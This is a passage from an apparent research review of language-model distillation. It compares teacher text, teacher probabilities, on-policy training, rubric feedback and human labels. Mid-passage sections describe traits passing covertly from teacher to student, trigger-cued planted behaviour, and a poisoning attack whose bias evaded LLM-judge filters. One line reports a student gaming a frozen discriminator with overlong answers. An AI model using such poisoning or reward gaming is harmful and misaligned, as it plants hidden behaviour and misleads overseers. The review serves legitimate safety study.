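Training on 12 tokens sampled from the teacher worked almost as well as training on its full distribution, because the two produce similar gradients. In a smaller model, the gradient from 12 sampled tokens was within 4 degrees of the full-distribution gradient, while the gradient from the teacher's 50 most likely tokens was off by 48 degrees. On the benchmarks, both students trained on truncated distributions still beat the one trained without a teacher.

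Even an average of 2.4 distinct sampled tokens gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement from the full distribution. With a 300M student and a 3B teacher, the loss was 2.81 without a teacher, 2.77 with those sampled tokens, and 2.75 with the full distribution.

The advantage also shrank with more data. When Anshumann and colleagues trained the 300M student on 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, all three kinds of target gave a loss of 2.48. The students with a teacher still scored slightly higher on the benchmarks (46.2 against 45.0). We'd expect this if probabilities mainly reduce noise, since a longer run averages out more of that noise.

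However, none of these students trained on teacher text. Their context always came from web pages, and the student without a teacher trained on the words a person had written. The experiment shows how many draws from the teacher's distribution a student needs per position, but it doesn't directly compare training on teacher text with training on teacher probabilities.

### Direct comparisons of text and probabilities

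The same limitation applies to *Let the Data Decide* (Yuan, Li and Xu, 2026), in which a student continued pretraining on a fixed collection of existing text, with either the actual next token or the teacher's probabilities as the target. Neither target was better overall. The actual next token gave better results on hard reasoning and mathematics, while the teacher's probabilities did better on common sense, factual retrieval and reading comprehension.

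Yuan and colleagues trained a student on the actual next token for maths and code and on the teacher's probabilities for general text. It consistently outperformed students trained on only one of these targets. In maths and code, the teacher's distribution was more concentrated and already gave the actual token a high probability. Choosing the target token by token, based on the teacher's uncertainty or the probability it gave the actual token, worked less well than splitting by domain. They kept only the teacher's top-k probabilities, so truncation may explain some of the weakness of the student trained on probabilities alone.

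In a cleaner test, both students train on the same teacher text, but only one also gets the teacher's probabilities. *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* (Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues, 2024) ran this test with two 7B teachers and three students of 350M to 560M parameters. Every student trained on the teachers' answers to questions and summaries of dialogues. Adding probabilities raised the average score from 72.0 to 74.3 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and from 49.3 to 51.8 on QED, a smaller test of the same kind. The gains on the other three tasks were between 0.7 and 1.4 points. However, an OPT-350M student with a Llama teacher did slightly worse with the probabilities on two of the five tasks.

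In one study, students trained on the teacher's probabilities with half the data beat students trained on its text alone with all the data. This matches the theory that a student without probabilities needs more examples. The method for comparing probabilities was rough because the models had different vocabularies, and a better method might have shown a larger gain.

Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) report a much larger gap in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*. At Nvidia, they had a 32B Qwen teacher sort synthetic financial headlines into 35 categories. They made the students by removing some of the teacher's layers and internal units (pruning), then trained them on its output. At 16% of the teacher's size, a student trained on text had a macro F1 score of 0.52, and one trained on probabilities scored 0.71. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each category and averages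 the results, with a maximum of 1.

Most of this gap can't be credited to the probabilities alone, because the two students differed in three ways:

- The text-trained student updated only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen model. The probability-trained student updated the main layers themselves.
- The text-trained student saw only the teacher's category labels, while the probability-trained student also saw its reasoning traces.
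- The probability-trained student, of course, had the probabilities.

As a control, Ghita and colleagues ran both training procedures on the full-size teacher, without pruning it. The adapter version scored 0.71 and the probability version 0.85, so a large part of the gap was there before pruning.

The test labels also came from the teacher, so the scores measure agreement with the teacher rather than accuracy, and the teacher's own score was 100% by definition.

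The other results don't clearly favor training on probabilities either. Among students half the teacher's size that trained on labels without reasoning traces, the version that used probabilities was the least reliable of the four tested, and its accuracy collapsed at 400,000 examples. The text-trained, label-only students had the lowest error in the probabilities they assigned to categories, although their macro F1 was lower than that of students trained on probabilities and reasoning traces.

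| Study | What the text-trained student read | What the probability-trained student read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Rush | Teacher's translations | Human translations | Text better on one language pair, about equal on the other |
| Anshumann and colleagues | Web text | The same web text | Probabilities slightly better |
| Yuan and colleagues | Existing text | The same existing text | Depends on the task |
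| Boizard and colleagues | Teacher's answers | The same answers | Probabilities better by 0.7 to 2.4 points on average |
| Ghita and colleagues | Teacher's labels | Teacher's labels and reasoning | Probabilities much better at small sizes, but with other differences |

These studies suggest that seeing the teacher's probabilities helps the student modestly when the amount of teacher text is fixed. The larger advantage of probabilities may be flexibility, since the teacher can also score text that the student wrote, which the next section covers.

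### Access, storage and tokenizers

Practical obstacles often prevent developers from using logit matching. The most basic is access, since commercial interfaces usually return only text. An interface that returned the probabilities of only the top few tokens would be more useful, but the developer would then face the truncation problem.

Storage is the next obstacle. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the teacher produces 128,000 probabilities at every position. Anshumann and colleagues calculate that saving all of them for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes. Their method instead stores 12 sampled tokens per position at three bytes each, or about 36 terabytes in total. According to Yuan and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 models used a similar approach with 256 sampled tokens per position.

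The alternative, running the teacher during training, is slower. With an 8B teacher and a 3B student, Anshumann and colleagues found that training from stored samples ran 1.7 times as fast as training with the teacher running alongside. With a smaller pair of models, it ran 2.6 times as fast.

Stored probabilities also apply only to the exact context in which the teacher computed them. Anshumann and colleagues at first shuffled the documents differently for the teacher and the student, so the two models sometimes saw different text before the same word. In one such run, the student got only 79% of the improvement it would have had with the teacher running alongside it. When the order matched and the sequences were longer, it got 96%.

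Comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities directly requires a shared set of tokens, and this is the hardest limit to get around. The tokenizer of Bloomz, one of the student models used by Boizard and colleagues, contains only about 30% of Mistral's vocabulary. Different tokenizers also split the same sentence at different places, so the teacher's tenth token may be in a different word from the student's.

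Boizard and colleagues solved this by ignoring which token each probability belongs to. Their method sorts both models' probabilities from largest to smallest, pads the shorter list with zeros, and adds up the differences. In the Tanzania example, this gives 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. But a student that gave Dar es Salaam 0.7 and Dodoma 0.2 would have a difference of zero, even though it gave the wrong city the higher probability. The method therefore also needs the ordinary loss on the teacher's text to teach the student which token is right, because the sorted probabilities only teach it how confident to be.

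Training on text avoids all of these problems. The student can use its own tokenizer on the teacher's answers, and the answers take up little more space than any other text file.

### Text can carry traits unrelated to its meaning

Text can also carry more than a reader would notice. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a preference for a particular animal and had it write data with no visible connection to animals, such as sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal, but a student trained on the data still came to prefer it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes and extends this work.

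Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. The idea can be sketched in a few lines. Let $\theta$ be the shared starting parameters and $\theta+\delta$ the teacher's parameters after it has acquired the preference. Let $J$ describe how much the model's outputs on the training text change when each parameter changes. If $\delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

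$$\delta\cdot\eta J^{\top}J\delta=\eta\,\|J\delta\|^2\ \ge\ 0$$

This can't be negative, whatever the training text is about. So learning to imitate the teacher on numbers tends to move the student towards the teacher in general, including its preference for the animal. If the two models start from different parameters, the gap between them is large and the argument no longer holds.

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced the preference to a small set of positions in the data where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. When they excluded those positions from training, most of the effect disappeared. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers predicted which preferences would pass on by computing a vector from the teacher's internal activations and adding it to a model while it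 was answering. Students picked up the preferences that this vector could induce.

Early evidence suggested that shared initialisation was essential. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models. The steering-vector researchers also found none when they tested three animals between 7B Qwen and OLMo models in both directions. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that liked dogs, the Qwen student chose dogs 5.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% before training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that this is because the student can recover a preference from a pattern in the numbers only if its internal structure links the two in the same way as the teacher's.

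Tang and colleagues found that the effect can occur without shared initialisation, but is much weaker. They trained many students with different settings, using Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly documented models. They measured how much more probability each student gave to the animal than control students did. The controls were trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference. The table shows how often a student beat every control, and the typical gain among the students that did.

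| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initialisation, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initialisation, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initialisation and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

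The 19% represents 5,010 students, while random variation would rarely produce more than 586. But a median gain of 0.8 points is small, and the models were mostly tiny by current standards. The negative results from Qwen and OLMo are compatible with these numbers, since an effect this weak would be easy to miss when testing three animals.

Tang and colleagues also found that the order of the numbers often doesn't matter much. They recorded how often the biased teacher began its answers with each number and built artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. Pythia students trained on these sequences kept 40–92% of the effect, but OLMo students kept only 5–36%. Earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers largely removed the effect in chat models, so the frequencies probably carry more of the signal in some models than in others.

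Skills, as well as preferences, can pass on this way. In one experiment in *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill too complicated to put in a prompt. The student acquired some of this skill from unrelated data, but the effect was significant only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities. In another experiment, sampled tokens were enough for substantial transfer. The student remained worse than the teacher in every case.

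This hidden channel is probably weak in ordinary distillation, where a large teacher trains a smaller model that was pretrained separately. It could matter more when the teacher and student are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. It might also matter for pruned students such as Nvidia's, which start from what remains of the teacher's parameters, though the experiments above didn't test this. The channel may also work between unrelated models when the text has richer content than numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering.

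### Planted behaviour and bias

A student can also pick up a teacher's unwanted behaviour more directly, from examples of it in the training data. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained teachers to give a fixed, harmless reply whenever a prompt contained a particular cue. They trained smaller students on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the cue. Some students had no teacher and learned from human-written answers, except on the cue prompts, where the answer was the fixed reply. Some trained only on the teacher's text. Others trained on both the same text and the teacher's probabilities, which Sumit and colleagues call full distillation.

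They scored each student by how often the cue produced the fixed reply, minus how often similar but meaningless cues did. They ran the text-only version for two combinations of model family and cue placement where the teacher had made a difference:

| Teacher and student | No teacher | Text only | Text and probabilities | Share passed on by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3B to 0.5B | 0.013 | 0.398 | 0.513 | 77% |
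| Llama, 3B to 1B | 0.030 | 0.108 | 0.190 | 49% |

The last column is calculated the same way as "gap recovered". For Qwen, training on text took the student from 0.013 to 0.398, which is 77% of the way to the 0.513 it reached with full distillation. So without probabilities, most of the planted behaviour passed on for Qwen and about half in the other case. These are rough estimates because each figure averages three runs.

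Students with teacher text and students with no teacher trained on the same fixed reply to the 150 cue prompts, so the teacher text's contribution came from the 2,850 ordinary answers, the only part that differed. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a model learns text from its own family more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few unusual examples. The training loss supports this, averaging 0.6–1.0 on teacher text and 1.9–2.1 on human answers. On this explanation, the ordinary answers make it easier to learn the behaviour from the examples that show it, but contain no hidden trace of it themselves.

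When the cue always appeared at the end of the prompt, Llama and Gemma students learned the behaviour almost as well from the 150 examples alone, without a teacher, as they did with full distillation (0.886 against 0.910 for Llama). When none of the training prompts contained the cue, no student from any model family learned the behaviour. A developer who controls the prompts can therefore block this simple kind of planted behaviour, but the result doesn't cover cues designed to survive distillation.

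Bias in everyday answers is harder to keep out, because the teacher writes it into the training data without any special cue. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) added 25 biased examples to a teacher's fine-tuning data, 0.25% of the total. On the targeted task, the teacher gave biased answers 69.4% of the time and the student 76.9%. The method worked whether the student trained on the teacher's text or its probabilities, and automatic filters, including language models acting as judges, did not reliably catch the bias.

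## Does it matter whether the teacher or the student writes the training text?

A student trained on the teacher's answers only ever practises continuing text that the teacher wrote. After training it has to continue its own text, including mistakes the teacher would rarely have made. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. On-policy training tries to remove it by having the student write its own answers during training while the teacher scores them. Training on text from elsewhere, usually the teacher's, is off-policy. (The terms come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. A "policy" is the system's way of choosing its next action.)

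### How errors compound

Suppose a student has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each token and, in the worst case, never recovers from it. An answer of 100 tokens then contains about 5 bad tokens on average, while one of 1,000 tokens contains about 368, or roughly 75 times as many. If the student recovered immediately, the longer answer would average only one bad token. Real students fall somewhere in between, since they saw plenty of flawed text in pretraining and sometimes correct themselves. Compounding errors are therefore most worrying in long reasoning traces.

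The problem is older than language models. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts how earlier theorists showed that errors build up when a machine learns by copying an expert's demonstrations. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, let the learner act and then asked the expert what to do in the situations the learner reached. On-policy distillation does much the same with text that the student writes.

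### Training on the student's attempts

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a widely cited write-up from an AI company, describes a simple version:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote.
3. The training software subtracts the teacher's log-probability from the student's. A large positive difference marks a token that the student found likely and the teacher did not.
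4. An update makes those tokens less likely and makes tokens the teacher rated higher than the student did more likely.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

One of the lab's examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. A 4B student treated it as arithmetic and got it wrong. The 235B teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It barely penalised the wrong final answer, which followed from the text before it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the student a single "wrong" signal for the whole attempt.

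The teacher also needs little compute when the student writes the text, because it reads a finished answer in one pass instead of writing one token by token. But the teacher must supply probabilities for text it did not write, and the two models must normally share a tokenizer, so most commercial teachers can't be used this way.

### Forward and reverse KL

The logit matching described so far minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, in which the teacher's probabilities $q$ weight the sum. Researchers call this forward KL. Swapping the two models gives reverse KL, in which the student's probabilities $p$ do the weighting:

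$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The two agree when the student copies the teacher perfectly, since both are then zero. They differ in which imperfect copy they prefer. Suppose the prompt asks for a city in Tanzania, and the teacher gives Arusha and Mwanza 0.495 each and leaves 0.01 for nonsense. Here are two students that fall short in different ways:

| Student | Arusha | Mwanza | Nonsense | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
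|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Settles on one answer | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that covers both good answers, even though it writes nonsense 30% of the time, while reverse KL is lower for the one that almost always says Arusha. Papers therefore call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a cluster of likely outputs.

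*MiniLLM* (2023) is one of the two papers that established on-policy distillation for language models. It argues that a small student can't match everything a large teacher might write, so forward KL makes the student spread probability onto text the teacher would never write. MiniLLM therefore trains the student with reverse KL on the student's own text.

The other, *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), introduced Generalised Knowledge Distillation (GKD), which allows different divergences and mixtures of text. In one experiment, the teacher and student were the same size. The teacher, fine-tuned on GSM8K's school word problems, scored 20.5%, and the student started at 14.4%. Students trained with GKD outscored the teacher, and those trained on their own text did better than those trained on a fixed dataset.

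Reverse KL has a weakness, which shows up in the gradient. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive it for each token's logit:

$$p_i\left(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right)$$

Because the reverse KL gradient is multiplied by $p_i$, it is close to zero for a token the student almost never writes. For the student that settled on Arusha, the gradient for Mwanza is −0.045 with reverse KL and −0.485 with forward KL, so forward KL pushes the missing answer up about ten times as strongly. If the student gives high probability to a token that the teacher gives almost none, the log-ratio can become huge and destabilise training. Thinking Machines Lab therefore trains a student on teacher text first, so that it has some chance of writing the right kind of thing, and then uses reverse KL.

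Who writes the text and which KL to use are separate choices. They usually go together because a token sampled from the teacher gives an estimate of forward KL and a token sampled from the student gives an estimate of reverse KL. With the full probabilities, a developer can use either KL on text from either model.

### Gains and costs in Qwen3 and at Thinking Machines Lab

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) brought the method wide attention. The team started with an 8B student that had already trained off-policy on a teacher's output, and continued its training in two ways. A GPU hour is one graphics processor working for one hour.

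| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (expert science questions) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation worked better than reinforcement learning and used a tenth as much compute. The table doesn't show whether it also works better than training on teacher text, because the student had already done that training and nobody tested another 1,800 hours of it.

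Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 reasoning traces from the OpenThoughts dataset and reached 60% on AIME 2024. It then switched to on-policy distillation and reached 70% after about 150 updates, covering 77,000 prompts. The lab used Qwen3-8B, which is the same size as the student, as the teacher for this stage because it worked slightly better than the 32B version.

The lab estimated that reaching 70% with teacher text alone would have taken about 2 million prompts, though it didn't run that training. By that estimate, on-policy distillation went from 60% to 70% with a ninth of the compute if the teacher text already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher had to write it. If we also count the compute for the first 400,000 prompts in both routes, the savings shrink to about 3.4 and 4.4 times. Most of the compute in the route with on-policy distillation still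 went on teacher text.

### One student trained several ways

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods most directly. The student was Qwen3-4B and the teacher Qwen3-30B-A3B, both answering without a long reasoning trace. Every method used the same set of about 17,000 maths problems. The scores are averages over four contests (two years of AIME and two rounds of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament).

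| Training | What the teacher provides | Average score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 15.6 | – |
| Teacher text | Answers written in advance | 17.3 | 4% |
| On-policy, probabilities | A probability for each token the student writes | 32.8 | 42% |
| On-policy, rubrics | Written criteria and pass/fail marks | 45.9 | 74% |
| (Teacher) | | 56.5 | |

The best result came from feedback that used no probabilities. For each prompt, the teacher writes four answers and the student writes eight. The teacher then reads all twelve and writes a rubric of 4 to 12 criteria that its own answers tend to meet and the student's tend to miss. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 5. The teacher marks each student answer against each criterion, without seeing its own answers. The score is the weighted share of criteria passed, and a reinforcement-learning update makes the higher-scoring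 answers more likely.

In one example, the student has to find an $n$ for which $n^3+3n^2+2n+1$ is a multiple of 2,024. There is none, because $n^3+3n^2+2n$ is the product of three consecutive numbers and therefore even, which makes the whole expression odd. One student answer factorised the expression and reasoned coherently but missed the general argument about odd and even. It passed criteria worth 17 of the 22 points and scored 0.77. Another invented a derivation and guessed 337. It earned only the 5 points for stating a final answer and scored 0.23. When the teacher gave each answer a single overall mark instead, the scores were 0.70 and 0.55, a much smaller gap.

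The rubric method needs only text from the teacher, but it takes 13 teacher calls per prompt (four answers, one rubric and eight rounds of marking), while ordinary teacher text takes one. The rubrics also depend on what the student is currently writing, so nobody can prepare them in advance. Hong and colleagues estimate that a full run through a commercial interface costs about $1,500.

Much of the benefit seems to come from having the teacher grade the student's work, whatever form the grades take. In a version of the experiment with GPT-5.2 as teacher, the student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 24.2% to 65.0% with rubrics and to 62.5% with single overall marks. Using one teacher answer instead of four made a much larger difference, lowering the rubric result to 47.1%.

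Hong and colleagues also tested why probabilities did worse than marks, using 3,120 attempts at AIME 2024 problems. Rubric scores ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one 90% of the time. The teacher's average log-probability did so only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. One plausible reason is that the teacher assigns higher probability to fluent, familiar-looking mistakes than to correct solutions in an unfamiliar style.

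### Why teacher text gained so little there

A gain of 1.7 points is much smaller than the improvements from teacher text in other studies. Thinking Machines Lab's student scored 60% on AIME 2024 after training on teacher text, and *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) reports a score of 5.2% for the same model before that training. The settings in Hong and colleagues' experiment probably explain a good part of the difference.

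For the on-policy methods, they list a learning rate (the size of each training step) of $10^{-6}$ and one pass over the data, but they give no separate values for the teacher-text run. If that run used the same values, it barely trained the student. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026), which also compares the two approaches, uses a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for on-policy distillation but $10^{-5}$ and three passes for teacher text.

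Hong and colleagues also trained on a small dataset of an unpromising kind. Thinking Machines Lab used more than twenty times as many prompts, and its teacher wrote long reasoning traces, while Hong and colleagues' teacher answered without them. In Guha and colleagues' experiment on trace length, cutting the teacher's traces to a few hundred tokens removed most of the benefit.

Some of the large on-policy gains may come from the student using, with its long reasoning mode off, an ability it already had with the mode on. With the mode on, the same student scored 70.4% on AIME 2024 before any training, more than the 63.3% it reached after rubric training with the mode off. When Hong and colleagues trained and tested with the mode on, using GPT-5.2 as teacher, rubrics added only 5 points.

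The experiment is therefore good evidence that a student can improve a lot from feedback on its own attempts with 17,000 prompts, but weak evidence about how much the same student could improve from teacher text with a higher learning rate, more data and longer traces.

### A discriminator in place of the teacher's marks

It is possible to train on-policy while asking the teacher for only one answer per prompt. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call their method Generative Adversarial Distillation, or GAD. They train a second model, the discriminator, to give the teacher's answer $y_t$ a higher score $D$ than the student's answer $y_s$, by minimising

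$$-\log\sigma\big(D(y_t)-D(y_s)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The student's reward is the discriminator's score, so it learns to write answers that are hard to tell from the teacher's. The two models take turns updating.

They used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and GPT-4o as the judge. These are the scores on 500 held-out conversations:

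| Student | Before training | Teacher text | GAD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 51.7 |

GAD scored highest in every row, and human judges also preferred it. How much it added depended on the student. For the 7B Qwen model, teacher text closed 17% of the gap between the untrained student and GPT-5-Chat, and GAD closed 70%. For the small Llama model, teacher text closed 47% and GAD 53%, so plain teacher text accounted for nearly all of the gain. The gap itself is at most 8 points, and the researchers used GPT-4o scores to choose which version of each student to report.

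Students trained on teacher text shared more short word sequences with the teacher than GAD students did, but scored lower. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that training on teacher text teaches a lot of surface wording.

GAD still starts with one pass of ordinary training on teacher text. Without it, the 7B student's score was 49.7 instead of 50.8, probably because the discriminator could easily tell the untrained student's answers from the teacher's. The discriminator also has to keep learning. When it was frozen, the student began raising the score it got from the discriminator within about 300 updates by writing very long answers, up to 1,300 tokens.

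In Hong and colleagues' GPT-5.2 experiment, the method raised the student's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition only from 24.2% to 27.5%. They suggest that the student's answers were so unlike the teacher's that the discriminator gave them all similarly low ratings, which left the student little to learn from.

### Does on-policy text help when everything else is equal?

Most comparisons of on-policy with off-policy training change several things at once, such as the loss, the learning rate and the amount of feedback. Piskorz and colleagues varied them one at a time. They trained 1B Llama students with 8B teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, after fine-tuning each teacher on the task so that the student had something to learn from it.

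The best on-policy setting averaged 72% and the best off-policy setting 73%. The direction of the KL mattered more. Students trained with forward KL scored 71–73% regardless of who wrote the text and which of two learning rates they used, while scores with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. The off-policy students had access to the teacher's full probabilities, but a further test estimated the KL from single sampled tokens, which for forward KL on the teacher's answers amounts to training on the teacher's text. With forward KL, who wrote the text still made little difference.

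They also tested a common claim that on-policy training protects a student's other abilities. On seven unrelated benchmarks, scores moved by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one, and it made little difference whether the text was on-policy or off-policy. Di and colleagues do offer a theoretical reason to expect some protection. If we treat the untrained student as a second teacher, minimizing forward KL gives the average of the two teachers' probabilities, while minimizing reverse KL gives the square root of their product, rescaled.

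Suppose a question has ten possible answers. The old student gives the right one a probability of 0.99, and the new teacher, which has learned nothing about the subject, gives each answer 0.1. The right answer ends up with a probability of 0.55 under forward KL and 0.77 under reverse KL. Reverse KL does worse when the new teacher is confidently wrong. If there are only two possible answers, and the old student still gives the right one 0.99 but the new teacher gives it one in a million, the right answer ends up with about 0.5 under forward KL and 0.01 under reverse KL.

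In Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, training on their own text did help students solve problems harder than those in their training. After learning an arithmetic puzzle with three numbers, these students did 10–15% better on a version with four. The choice of text also affected style. When the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish, nearly every student switched to Spanish. The exceptions were students trained on their own English text with reverse KL.

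The study's main limitation is that the teacher's answers were short. They averaged 94 to 135 tokens in the three main tasks, which leaves errors little room to compound. On-policy training with reverse KL scored best in a single run on maths problems with 622-token answers. So the study is good evidence that on-policy text adds little on short tasks, but much weaker evidence about long reasoning.

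### When the teacher can't follow the student

On-policy training removes the student's mismatch by creating one for the teacher, which now has to judge text unlike its own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, measured this by giving teachers part of a student's attempt at a maths problem and letting them finish it. The scores are averages over five contests:

| Teacher | Starting from scratch | After half of the student's attempt | After 90% |
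|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.0 | 28.9 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.6 | 37.1 | 36.5 |

The steep fall in the top row comes from a teacher no larger than its student, and the student was the raw pretrained version of the same 4B model. Zhang and colleagues did not test the teachers from the halfway point of their own attempts, so some of the drop could come from starting midway rather than from the student's mistakes.

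The remedy was to train the teacher to finish student attempts correctly before it began teaching. This raised the Qwen teacher's score to 49.9 when it continued half-finished attempts, and raised its student's final average from 31.5 to 35.3. The teacher taught better even though its own score from scratch fell by 6.6 points. This training needs gold answers because the teacher's reward depends on getting the right result.

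How much a student learns from a teacher also depends on how similar the two models already are. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7B student from two 4B teachers with similar scores. The student learned more from the teacher whose likely next tokens overlapped more with its own.

But a similar teacher is no use if it has no new abilities to pass on. In another of their experiments, a 1.5B student that had improved through reinforcement learning then trained on-policy with a 7B teacher from the same family. The teacher scored slightly higher than the student, yet the student fell back to roughly its level before reinforcement learning.

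Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, questioned whether the student needs to keep writing new text at all. In their alternative, the student answers every prompt once before training starts, the teacher scores those answers once, and training reuses them throughout. Across 17 pairs of teacher and student, this beat on-policy training in 14, by as much as 13.6 points, and ran up to 11.4 times as fast. In the other three pairs it was at most 2.6 points behind. These are averages over four maths contests:

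| Student and teacher | Overlap | Untrained | On-policy | Fixed student text | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B | 62.5% | 9.0 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3, 4B and 30B | 62.5% | 18.3 | 44.9 | 57.4 | 62.1 |
| Nemotron, 30B and its maths specialist | 89.3% | 67.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

Overlap is the share of the student's 64 most likely next tokens that are also among the teacher's 64 most likely. When it is low, the student's answers tend to get longer as on-policy training goes on and fall into loops of self-correction, and the teacher's scores for the later parts become less useful. Answers written before training are usually shorter, so the teacher's scores stay useful to the end.

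The student's own text still had an advantage, even when it was out of date. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the student's fixed answers with the teacher's and changed nothing else, both student-teacher pairs they tested did worse. This also makes the on-policy baseline in Hong and colleagues' comparison, which used a similar 4B student and 30B teacher, less convincing, because training on probabilities might have come closer to the rubrics with fixed student text.

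The two groups disagree about whether to train on teacher text first. Li and colleagues found that a warm-up on teacher text fixed on-policy runs that otherwise failed. Zhao and colleagues found that one pass over teacher text raised the overlap slightly but left the student worse off than training on its own fixed answers from the start. This may be partly because Zhao and colleagues mostly used students that could already follow instructions. With a raw pretrained student, the first answers were too poor to learn from, and ordinary on-policy training worked better.

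A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can measure the overlap on a sample of the student's answers before choosing a method. Across the 17 pairs, the fixed text tended to have a larger advantage when the overlap was lower (a correlation of −0.73). This result covers only maths training, and most of the pairs were from the Qwen3 family.

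## How does teacher text compare with human-labelled examples?

Whether teacher text or human-labelled examples work better depends mostly on what the student has to write. When the output is a short label, students trained on human labels usually score higher, sometimes by less than a point and sometimes by more than ten. When the output is a worked solution, small students often learn more from a teacher's solutions than from human ones.

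### Early students needed few labels, but their teachers needed many

In *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-Large, which has 340M parameters, on 2,500 to 390,000 gold labels per task. They then used this teacher's class probabilities for 1.3 to 8 million unlabelled texts to train pretrained students of 4M to 110M parameters. With 8 million book reviews, an 11M student matched its teacher. Much of the benefit came from the extra text. A student distilled only on the texts of the labelled set averaged 82.1 across six tasks, compared with 81.6 when fine-tuned on the gold labels.

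If no large pool of similar text exists, a language model can write one. Tang, Lu and Lin (2019), in *Natural Language Generation for Effective Knowledge Distillation*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on a task's training sentences, sampled 800,000 new sentences from it, and had a BERT-Large trained on human labels score each one. The student was a tiny network in which only the word vectors were pretrained. On SST-2, where the task is to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive, the student reached 92.7% accuracy when trained on BERT's scores and 87.6% when trained on the human labels. The teacher reached 94.9%. With sentences from real film reviews in place of the generated ones, the student reached 92.0%.

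Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Zero-Label Language Learning*, did not give the teacher gold labels either. They showed a Google language model up to 32 real, unlabelled examples, described the label they wanted (a negative review, say), and had it write a new example. Across six text-classification datasets, a BERT-Large student trained on the generated examples averaged 87.6%, against 87.8% with gold labels. The comparison slightly favours the generated data, because the student trained on it also used a semi-supervised training method and a filter for doubtful examples.

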